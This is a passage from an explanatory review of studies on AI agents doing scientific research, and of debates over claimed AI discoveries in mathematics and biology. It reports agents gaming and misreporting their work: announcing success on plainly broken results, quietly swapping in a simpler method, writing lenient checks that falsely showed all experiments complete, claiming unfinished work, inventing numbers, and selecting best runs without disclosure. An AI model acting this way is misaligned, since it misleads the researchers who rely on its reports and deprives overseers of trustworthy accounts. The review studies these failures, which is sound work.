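- They drifted from the plan when the programming got hard. One training program ran into time limits after 1 per cent of its steps, so the agent replaced the new method it was supposed to test with a simpler, standard one.
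- They lost track of earlier decisions and ran experiments with settings that differed from the plan.
- They announced success when the results were plainly broken, such as an average error of exactly zero.
- They lacked practical knowledge of the field. One chose a setting that would have required far more computing than its six-hour limit allowed.
- They designed weak experiments. One went on comparing methods even though its baseline performed 95 per cent below published results.

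The false announcements of success are the most directly relevant to whether these systems follow the evidence, because a scientist who sees an error of exactly zero normally suspects a bug. Trehan and Chopra think preference optimisation is a likely cause, since it rewards agreeable answers more than sceptical ones. They didn't test this explanation, and four projects were too few to show how common each fault is.

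The accepted paper is a better example of belief revision, because a negative result led to a new question. But people gave prompts along the way and ended most of the failed experiments themselves. They also edited the paper twice with Claude Code, the second time to tone down its claims. Trehan and Chopra rated the experimental design, execution and writing as at least 95 per cent AI work, though much of the scepticism came from people.

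### Dropping ideas too soon

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used newer models and reviewers who knew the questions well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives inputs unlike those it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors, but without seeing the human paper. The original authors then reviewed its work.

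They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but problems arose when the agents tested them.

These agents gave up hypotheses too easily, rather than clinging to refuted ones. The agent on the tabular question rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

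Evidence against the projects themselves had little effect on the two agents. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A scientist has to judge how strong a result is before she changes her mind. Counting how often an agent revises its beliefs would not measure this judgment, so an agent that drops a good idea after one small test would score well.

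The agents handled some evidence well. The agent working on the persona question ran a fair comparison with a rival method and accepted the result, which overturned its paper's main claim. When a later experiment seemed to reverse the other agent's negative finding, that agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make their papers look better.

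The agents also fixed all but one of the technical problems themselves, including crashes on rented processors. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Repeating the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced similar failures. This agent did find a data set with real changes in the data, instead of using only artificial ones. But it used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for large experiments.

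Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Requiring a paper may also have encouraged an agent with no good answer to write up a negative result. But the scores were low enough that a more lenient reviewer would probably still have rejected both papers, and others can check the released reviews and logs.

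### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested many more projects. The researchers asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This gave 15 problems that an agent could study by computer, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. About half had no score to improve. One of these was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method could tolerate.

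The scientists also said what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned this into detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 corrections. Nine agents then received all the conditions in advance and attempted every problem, with internet access, no time limit and up to five rounds of work.

GPT-6 Astra read the papers, code and logs and graded each of the 135 papers four times on three tests. The integrity test checked whether the paper described work the agent had really done, with numbers that matched its records. The second test checked whether the paper, code and records were complete, and the third checked whether the work met the scientist's conditions for success. A criterion counted as met if the paper met it in at least three of the four gradings, and a paper had to meet every criterion to pass a test.

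No paper passed all three tests, and 114 failed the one for integrity. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent hadn't completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults, but the agents differed widely.

| Model | Integrity criteria met | Research criteria met | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Papers meeting at least 90% of success conditions, of 15 |
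|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 0 |

The score of zero out of 135 partly reflects how strict the grading was. In 128 cases, a required file or record was missing or inadequate, such as a dated plan written before the final experiments. A paper could fail to follow these instructions and still contain good science. No human had attempted the problems, so it is unclear how many papers by experienced researchers would have met every criterion. But the analysis or explanation was inadequate in 104 papers, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

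Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see why the agents stopped short. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch program. It then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews.

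In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but continued without fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried hard to improve one method, found that it still did worse than the existing method on all three additional materials, and wrote up the results. Reporting a failure honestly is good science, but Lee and colleagues criticise the agent for stopping there, since it had no time limit and could have tried a different approach.

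### Wrong numbers and invented numbers

GPT-6 Astra graded all the agents' papers, including its own, which it ranked first. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked scientists to read three papers each without telling them which agent wrote each one. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had met the research goal, and the grader agreed with all of them. Agreement was about 80 per cent on major weaknesses and 69 per cent on scientific quality. But the papers the scientists read came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this check can't show whether GPT-6 Astra scored its own papers too highly.

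Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company. This model passed twice as many of them on integrity as the original grader did, but ranked the developers' agents in the same order. The count of 114 failures therefore depends heavily on the grader, while the broad ranking looks more stable. Thirty papers are too few to rank the individual models.

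They also examined the errors by hand-labelling 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Consistent with this, the official grader very rarely found signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

Misattributing a number is a less worrying sign of a model's character than inventing one, but it can mislead a reader just as badly. It is also a failure to follow the evidence, because the agent has measured one thing and drawn a conclusion about another. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would miss 87 to 95 per cent of these errors.

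Real results can also mislead if an agent chooses among them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluator removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

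### What newer models changed

The integrity scores are the clearest sign of progress. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65 per cent of the integrity criteria, Opus 5 met 60 per cent, and Opus 5.5 met 90 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met 89 per cent and its GPT-6 Astra met 98 per cent, with 11 of Astra's papers passing the whole integrity test. These differences are large for models released within a few months of each other, even allowing for some bias in the grader.

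The integrity test results don't show whether newer models also ignore evidence less often while they work. The test compares a finished paper with its records, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues examined the reasoning during the work. An agent could report all its experiments correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Ríos-García and colleagues have published their tasks and software, so researchers could repeat the measurement on current models and, ideally, on human chemists too.

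Scientific quality has improved more slowly. GPT-6 Astra met 84 per cent of the research criteria, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only four of its 15 papers met at least 90 per cent of the scientist's conditions for success. The earlier problem of stopping too soon may also remain. GPT-6 Astra had no time limit, yet its median run took 1.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. However, longer runs by the same agent were no better on average, so extra time alone is unlikely to improve the results.

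## Whether these systems can find what their training does not contain

An agent could report its experiments honestly and weigh every result correctly, but still never discover anything important. Many critics expect this of language models because the models learn from what people have already written.

### The argument from the training distribution

A language model's output resembles the text it learned from. The most important discoveries contradict what most scientists believed and wrote at the time. Critics conclude that a model trained on that text would give such a discovery a very low probability, so it would rarely propose the idea and would tend to explain away evidence for it.

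Daniel Shechtman's fivefold diffraction pattern, which came from an alloy of aluminium and manganese, is a good example of this. Crystallographers had a proof that no crystal could produce it. They defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms form an arrangement that repeats at regular intervals in every direction. Rotating such an arrangement by an angle θ can leave it unchanged only if 2 cos θ is a whole number, which allows rotations of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees. Fivefold symmetry needs a rotation of 72 degrees, and 2 cos 72° is about 0.62.

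The proof was sound, but crystallographers had wrongly assumed that atoms could be well ordered only if their pattern repeated. The atoms in Shechtman's alloy follow strict rules, but their pattern never repeats. In the early 1990s crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal to include such materials, which they call quasicrystals. In the meantime, Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, gave sceptics a respectable alternative by arguing that the sample was a cluster of ordinary crystals joined at angles. A model trained on the crystallography of 1982 would have had far more support for Pauling's explanation than for Shechtman's.

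But the idea needed to explain quasicrystals was already in print. In the 1970s, the mathematician Roger Penrose found sets of tiles that cover a plane in a pattern that never repeats. In 1982, the crystallographer Alan Mackay showed that points arranged in this way would produce sharp diffraction spots with tenfold symmetry. Hardly anyone connected this work with real alloys until 1984. A system with access to the whole literature might have made the connection sooner, because the literature includes minority opinions as well as the consensus.

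The argument is also incomplete, because the probability a model gives to a claim depends on the text before it. A claim that is very unlikely in general can become likely after a page of measurements. Suppose someone puts the odds against a new kind of order at 10,000 to 1. A test result that is 100 times as likely if the order is real as if it is not brings the odds down to 100 to 1 against. After two more independent results of the same strength, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour.

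A model that revised its probabilities like this could overturn a consensus it had learned, so the argument works only if models are also bad at revising their probabilities. The agents that ignored measurements or dropped good ideas after one small test give that premise some support. But those were particular models, and nobody has shown that every system trained on text must fail in the same ways.

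The answer also depends on what counts as new. A new combination joins known things, such as an existing drug and a disease it wasn't designed for. A new result within a framework answers an open question with the field's accepted concepts and methods. A new framework changes the concepts themselves, as the discovery of quasicrystals changed what crystallographers meant by a crystal. The argument from the training distribution is mainly about new frameworks. It has little force against new combinations, because a model can easily join familiar parts into a sentence nobody has written before.

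### New combinations

A dispute about crystals illustrates how little novelty a new combination can involve. Google DeepMind announced that one of its models had generated more than two million new crystal structures, and judged about 380,000 of them promising enough to make in a laboratory. This wasn't a language model, but the same dispute could arise over one. Two chemists at the University of California, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a random sample. According to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor*, they had yet to find a truly novel compound and thought many were simple adaptations of known materials. DeepMind replied that it had checked every compound for novelty, and that many useful materials, including some in phones and sunscreens, came from swapping a single atom.

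The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as "new". A known structure with four kinds of atom, and ten plausible choices for each, allows 10,000 formulas, of which the literature may mention only a handful. Both sides accept that a machine can list the rest, but picking the few worth making is harder.

Language-model systems can pick out new combinations of known ideas, and some of these are useful. Robin, for instance, proposed a glaucoma drug for a different eye disease, and the drug did well in tests on cells. But the combinations may be rather similar to one another, as the comparison of hypotheses from 12 models suggested, so a long list doesn't guarantee a wide range.

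### Open problems in mathematics

A famous open problem is a stricter test, because mathematicians agree on what would solve it and know that many people have tried. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. One concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Cleverer arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured in 1946 that none could do much better. In its usual form, the conjecture is that for any ε above zero, the largest possible count is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

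In May 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal reasoning model had found a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. Nine outside mathematicians took part in verifying it (Zhang, 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*). The result is awkward for the argument that models cannot go beyond their training distribution. Much of the literature treated the conjecture as probably true, so the counterexample went against the expectations in the model's training text, and experts still accepted it.

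The result was new, but it fell within an existing framework. Erdős had stated the problem, and mathematicians already agreed on what a point, a distance and a proof were. Zhang observes more generally that even in its most autonomous scientific work, an AI system solves a precise problem for which people have supplied the criterion of success and the means of checking.

OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, and with the density set to 1, they are

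∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u,  ∇ · u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side gives the forces on it from differences in pressure and from internal friction. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Engineers use these equations every day, but mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000.

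In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem in 88 hours. According to La Opinión, the prize's organisers said that it appeared to be solved but that their review would take time. Until they finish, the claim has weaker outside support than the unit-distance result.

On 6 October, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small program check each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" reports OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

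A Lean proof makes it almost certain that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that it is the statement people care about. For example, mathematicians have long known that a flow stays smooth if it starts gently enough. A formal theorem that included this condition would pass the checker without solving the prize problem. Lean also doesn't check whether someone else had the idea first, which became important in the Navier–Stokes case.

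### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Anthropic claimed on 23 September 2026 that Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026).

The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists normally search large databases with software that looks for features listed in advance, so they miss oddities that nobody thought to list. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that a human expert can notice such oddities but can't read through billions of sequences. They wanted to know whether a language model could do both.

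About 950 agents, running on a model called Claude Mythos 5, worked for 21 hours and narrowed roughly 3,500 candidates to 20, one of which led to the announcement. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how they found it. A supervising agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of the genes for an odd group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the DNA as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T and noticed that a short motif repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report for people.

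The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. Laboratory work by Anthropic's scientists indicated that the array produces separate short RNA molecules, as a CRISPR array does. But ART lacks the genes that make CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long instead of about 30. The team also hasn't shown that the enzyme is active.

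A 2021 study in the Journal of Virology had already described such an enzyme in a giant virus called MarsHill, along with a stretch of non-coding DNA beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats, link them to the partner gene and propose that the three parts form a family of systems. People had also pointed the agents to the right region by telling them to look for undescribed partner genes next to the enzymes, although the instructions did not mention repeats.

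So even by Anthropic's account, ART is a new result within a framework, and the agents could build on a published clue. But they still had to decide that this stretch of DNA was worth a closer look. Gustavo Sudre, a professor of genomic neuroimaging and AI at King's College London, sees this as a real change from asking a model to analyse a particular data set. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him and several biologists who are more sceptical.

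Their main objection is that spotting a pattern is the easy part. Sudre himself thinks most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks AI is good at finding rare items in large amounts of data but less suited to imaginative breakthroughs. He also points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, one of whom used to work in the lab of CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna.

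The history of CRISPR supports the objection. Japanese researchers reported the odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not know what they had found. Biologists needed another 20 years to show that the sequences help bacteria fight viruses, and gene editing came later still. By that standard, Claude has done the equivalent of the 1987 work, which was a real contribution by people who were certainly scientists.

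### Who had the idea first

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that, days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says his team used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude located by itself. He had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

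Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He told CNN that information about it might have reached the model through training. He thinks it more likely that people at Anthropic knew more beforehand, and guided the search more closely, than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

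Mestre's findings were unpublished, so Claude could have found the pattern independently even if he saw it first. In that case, he would still deserve credit for it. Scientists often make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. His results would also be a useful check on Claude's, because a second group would have found the same repeats.

The Navier–Stokes dispute is similar. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, both mathematicians, had been working on the problem together and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Hours before OpenAI announced its result, Buckmaster publicly asked whether those drafts could have contributed to it, but stressed that he wasn't accusing anyone.

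OpenAI said that no person or AI at the company had seen the pair's work before it became public. At first it also said that anonymised data from people's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Days later it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the system in any way. As La Opinión reports it, this statement doesn't cover anything older.

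### Why a leak is hard to rule out

Checking that a finding is correct doesn't settle such disputes, because a stolen proof is as valid as an original one. They depend on whether information from the earlier work reached the system, and a very small amount would be enough. Picking one candidate out of 3,500 takes about 12 yes-or-no answers (log₂ 3,500), and a single remark that the interesting enzymes are in giant viruses could supply several of them. The Navier–Stokes prize goes either to a proof that flows stay smooth or to an example of one that doesn't, and learning which of these another team was successfully pursuing could save months.

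A company could search its training data for copies of Mestre's drafts, but a search for matching text would miss a paraphrase, or a hint that survived only in data derived from the drafts. A hint could also have come through people, in a conference talk or a conversation between colleagues. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they have to rely on the company, which would have to show that no hint of Mestre's work reached the model by any of these routes.

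Records of the agents' work help only in part. Yoon and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and that they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it quite plausible that Claude could have spotted the array unaided. But a model might also have learned in training that this family of enzymes was worth a closer look, and its transcript would then show the closer look but not where the idea came from.

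Developers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks that nobody has solved. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes asking Claude to design proteins that bind to particular targets, including two from recent competitions that were added so that Claude could not draw on earlier successes. This is hard to guarantee, because one of the two, GDF-8, is better known as myostatin, and drug companies have been making antibodies against it for years. A cleaner test would repeat the enzyme search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything, but models that old are probably too weak for the job.

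The doubt also affects how scientists use these tools. Finkelstein expects many to hesitate before giving the tools their unpublished results, and Mestre is already ending his projects with Claude.

Leaks are unlikely to explain all the new results, because somebody would have had to solve each problem privately and the solution would then have had to reach the right company. That is possible for a prize problem that several teams are chasing, but much less likely for hundreds of unrelated ones. If even a tenth of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts prove both correct and new, leaks will be a poor explanation for most of those. The unit-distance counterexample is already good evidence that a language model can produce a new result within an existing framework.

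### New frameworks

No comparable evidence supports the claim that models can produce new frameworks. Researchers have tested whether models can find the laws behind a set of observations, which is a necessary part of that ability.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT studied this with planets. Johannes Kepler worked out the shapes of planetary orbits from observations, and could predict where a planet would be without knowing what kept it on its path. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a force

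F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers falling apples and tides. Vafa's group wanted to know whether a network that predicted orbits well would have learned anything like it.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that researchers trained on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly. But when the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not resemble Newton's law. The formula that described its answers also changed from one sample of solar systems to another, so it hadn't learned a consistent wrong law either. The network seems to have used separate rules of thumb for different cases.

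This is convincing evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require knowledge of the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about what today's agents can discover, because the network had only 109 million weights, perhaps a ten-thousandth as many as the largest language models, and was trained to predict positions, not to find a law. Kepler also failed to find the law of gravity, despite having excellent data on orbits.

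The researchers also gave the data to three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in their context windows. These models too predicted the orbits well but came up with strange force laws. Newton's law appears many times in their training text, so they had almost certainly learned it but failed to use it.

A current agent could write a program to fit formulas to the orbits and would probably find the right one, but it might try Newton's law first because the law is famous. Zhang avoided this problem by inventing worlds with different physics. In one of them, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nobody is pushing it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, which appears in the training text mostly as an example of a mistaken theory. The most difficult, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas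 of physics.

Each test had four stages:

1. The model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and worked out rules that would explain them.
2. It rewrote the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply.
3. It used them to make numerical predictions about new situations.
4. It reviewed its own work for mistakes.

Each stage took place in a fresh session, and the model received only its own earlier answers. Two language models judged the results, and a person reviewed any round in which they disagreed too often. A run passed only if it succeeded at all of the first three stages. Zhang reported the review stage separately.

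Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in the world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World. A model had to pass three stages in a row to pass a run, so these results look worse than performance at any one stage. If the stages were independent and equally hard, a model that passed each one 74 per cent of the time would pass all three about 40 per cent of the time. Fifteen runs is also a small sample, so a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18 per cent.

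In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the size of the change wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. This mistake is easy to make in the simplest of the invented worlds, where force equals mass times velocity. Pushing a cart there with a constant force for twice as long moves it twice as far, while in ordinary physics without friction, a cart starting from rest would go four times as far. Someone who used the ordinary formula by habit would still predict correctly that the cart goes farther, but would get the distance wrong.

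This is what the argument from the training distribution predicts, and it is the best evidence for that argument. A physics student might well make similar mistakes, and newer models may make fewer. But when a run contained an earlier mistake, the model's review found none at least two-thirds of the time.

Passing all of these tests would still be easier than producing a new framework. Zhang chose observations that fitted the invented laws, whereas Shechtman had a single strange pattern that contradicted a century of crystallography. He had to suspect that the accepted theory was wrong before anyone could look for a better one.

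As far as Zhang knows, no AI system has yet gone from raw observations to a complete physical theory by itself. That isn't surprising, because people rarely do so either, and language-model agents have existed for only a few years. Some of the mistakes in Decay World may be simple to fix with a scaffold that turns the model's written rules into a program and uses it to calculate every prediction. This would stop the model from falling back on ordinary physics when it makes predictions, but the model would still have to notice when it needed new rules.

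## What the failures of present systems show about future ones

A failed test shows that one model, with one scaffold and one set of instructions, didn't do a task. A critic who claims that no such system could ever do it has to explain why the model failed. She then has to show that every system of that kind shares the defect, that the defect makes the task impossible and not just hard, and that no other part of the system can make up for it.

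Arguments about AI scientists often skip one of these steps. For example, Ding and Li (2025) found that language models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but kept missing anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues, who cite the study, conclude that a model can't learn how and when to abandon an idea from a literature filtered for successes. That may be right, but preference optimisation could produce the same failure. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in whether their training text included abandoned hypotheses. If models can't learn this from the literature, they might still learn it from experiments. According to King, Adam, which learned nothing from prose, revised the probabilities of its hypotheses after seeing results, so the task is not beyond all machines.

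Some failures also look more permanent than they are. In *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli (2023) asks whether the faults of language models are limited to early versions or come from the way the models work. In his test, a model was given two rows of six symbols and the meaning of each symbol, and had to choose which of five sentences fitted both rows. Guessing would score 20 per cent. Google's 2022 model PaLM scored 19.0 per cent with 8 billion weights, 19.9 with 62 billion and 21.9 with 540 billion. The best human raters got everything right, but the average rater scored only 37 per cent.

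Norelli's flat results suggest that making models larger doesn't help, but they can't show whether scores on his task were about to jump or would have stayed flat at any size. In the same collection of tests, the two smaller versions of PaLM scored 15 and 27 per cent at matching lines of computer code with descriptions, and the largest scored 90 per cent. Anyone who had seen only the first two scores would have badly underestimated the third.

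### How far each argument reaches

A measured failure applies to the models tested. An argument based on training applies to every model trained the same way, including future ones. An argument based on architecture, such as the one about fixed weights, applies to any model whose weights stay the same during a project, regardless of its training data. A conceptual argument applies to all machines or none, because it depends on what science or a scientist is.

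The philosopher Alessandra Buccella (2026) argues that AI tools could speed up the mechanical parts of research, but that full automation would turn science into "a caricature of itself", because science's authority depends on shared human goals, experiences and aspirations. Her argument is conceptual, so no experiment could refute it. If a machine cured a disease without human help, she could welcome the cure and still deny that the machine had done science.

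Some conceptual arguments about AI scientists also apply to human ones. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram asks whether AI will eventually solve every scientific question, and answers "inevitably and firmly no". His main reason is computational irreducibility, which means that for many processes there is no quicker way to find out what will happen than to work through every step. Human scientists can't skip the steps either, so this limit on what science can predict doesn't count against machines as scientists.

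The table sorts the main arguments by the systems they cover. "Applies" means that systems in that class have the feature criticized in the argument, whether or not the argument is convincing. "Lapses" means that they don't have it.

| Argument | Bare language model | Model with a scaffold | Model trained further on experiments or simulators | Different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore evidence or drop ideas too soon | Untested, since it can't run experiments | Applies to the agents in the studies | Untested | Lapses for Adam; untested for most others |
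| Published text omits failures and tacit knowledge | Applies | Applies, unless the scaffold supplies laboratory records | Lapses for recorded failures; untested for tacit knowledge | Lapses for failures if it learns from its own experiments |
| Preference optimisation narrows the range of ideas | Applies after that stage of training, not before | Applies if the scaffold only ranks ideas; untested if it adds new results | Untested | Lapses if nobody trains it on preferences |
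| Learning from past science makes new frameworks unlikely | Applies as a tendency | Untested | Untested | Lapses if it doesn't learn from the literature |
| Fixed weights prevent new hunches | Applies | Applies to the main model; untested if the agent trains a second one | Applies once training stops | Lapses if it keeps learning |
| Experts pass on their judgement in conversation | Applies | Untested | Applies unless experts help to train it | Untested |
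| Understanding requires credit for one's skills | Applies | Applies | Applies | Depends on whether it has awareness and control |
| Scientists need goals of their own | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies to any algorithm; lapses for something that builds and maintains itself |
| Someone must be accountable for the work | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies until institutions change their rules |

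The first four arguments are at least partly untested for models trained further on experiments or simulators, so they don't yet justify predicting that such models will fail. The last three apply to almost any system, but mostly because of how their supporters define understanding, agency and accountability, so better test scores wouldn't answer them.

An argument about the effects of a kind of training can also apply to models that never had that training, because developers often train one model on the output of another, which they call distillation. Bisht and colleagues cite Cloud and colleagues (2026), who found that a student model picked up its teacher's bias when trained only on sequences of numbers the teacher had generated. A model that nobody trained on human preferences might therefore inherit a narrow range of ideas from a teacher that had such training.

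### Inherent to what?

Bisht and colleagues say the shortcomings they describe are "inherent to the training and deployment strategy", but they "do not claim that AI scientists are impossible". These statements are consistent because faults inherent to one way of training and deploying AI need not affect systems built another way. Photographers who used ordinary film, for example, had to wait for it to be developed before they could see their pictures. Better lenses could not have removed the wait, but digital cameras did because they don't use film.

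Norelli's thesis describes a fault of this kind. During training, a model's weights change more in response to text to which the model gave a low probability. If it gave the true next token a probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so the push is 99 times as strong for a token given a 1 per cent chance as for one given a 99 per cent chance. Norelli objects that a scientist would check a surprising claim before believing it, while training moves the model towards the claim without checking it. He calls this a fundamental incompatibility with using language models as the basis of an artificial scientist.

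Norelli is right about the training step. But developers can check text before they train on it, and the objection doesn't apply to a laboratory result that an agent reads later, because reading it doesn't change the model's weights. The agent may still misjudge that result, but for other reasons. Norelli is more cautious about another fault, the models' poor grasp of the physical world, which he attributes to their having learned only from text "rather than a fundamental incapacity".

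Even an inherent fault can be a matter of degree. Preference optimisation can make a model very unlikely to propose an unusual hypothesis, but in theory the probability never falls to zero. A critic would therefore still have to show that no practical search could find the hypothesis.

Lee limits his claim about hunches to AI scientists "based on today's LLMs and agent architectures". He thinks a self-improving automated researcher "might happen eventually", though he expects it to take a while. He writes that developers may have to rethink the transformer and will at least have to overhaul the software that runs agents. If overhauling that software were enough, his objection would apply more to current agent software than to language models.

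Stuart denies pragmatic understanding only to "current or near-future" algorithms, but one of his main reasons would apply to any future algorithm too. He argues that an algorithm is a set of rules, and that rules are not agents. His other main reason is that the symbols an algorithm handles aren't connected to real things, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. He limits his conclusion because he allows that someone might solve this problem.

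Claims about what models can do "so far" need the same care with dates. In a January 2026 interview, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, said of novel discoveries, "I don't think models are there yet". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries*, which summarises the interview, also quotes the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy, who thought that models so far seemed mainly to combine existing results. Four months later OpenAI reported its counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. This did not contradict either man, since neither had said that models would never make a discovery.

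### When is a design different?

Critics who say that a different design could succeed rarely say how different it would have to be. Suppose developers train a language model further in a robotic laboratory, where the model proposes a reaction, robots run it, and the yield determines the reward. The network still reads and writes tokens, but it has now learned from chemical experiments as well as text, and it is unclear whether it still counts as a language model.

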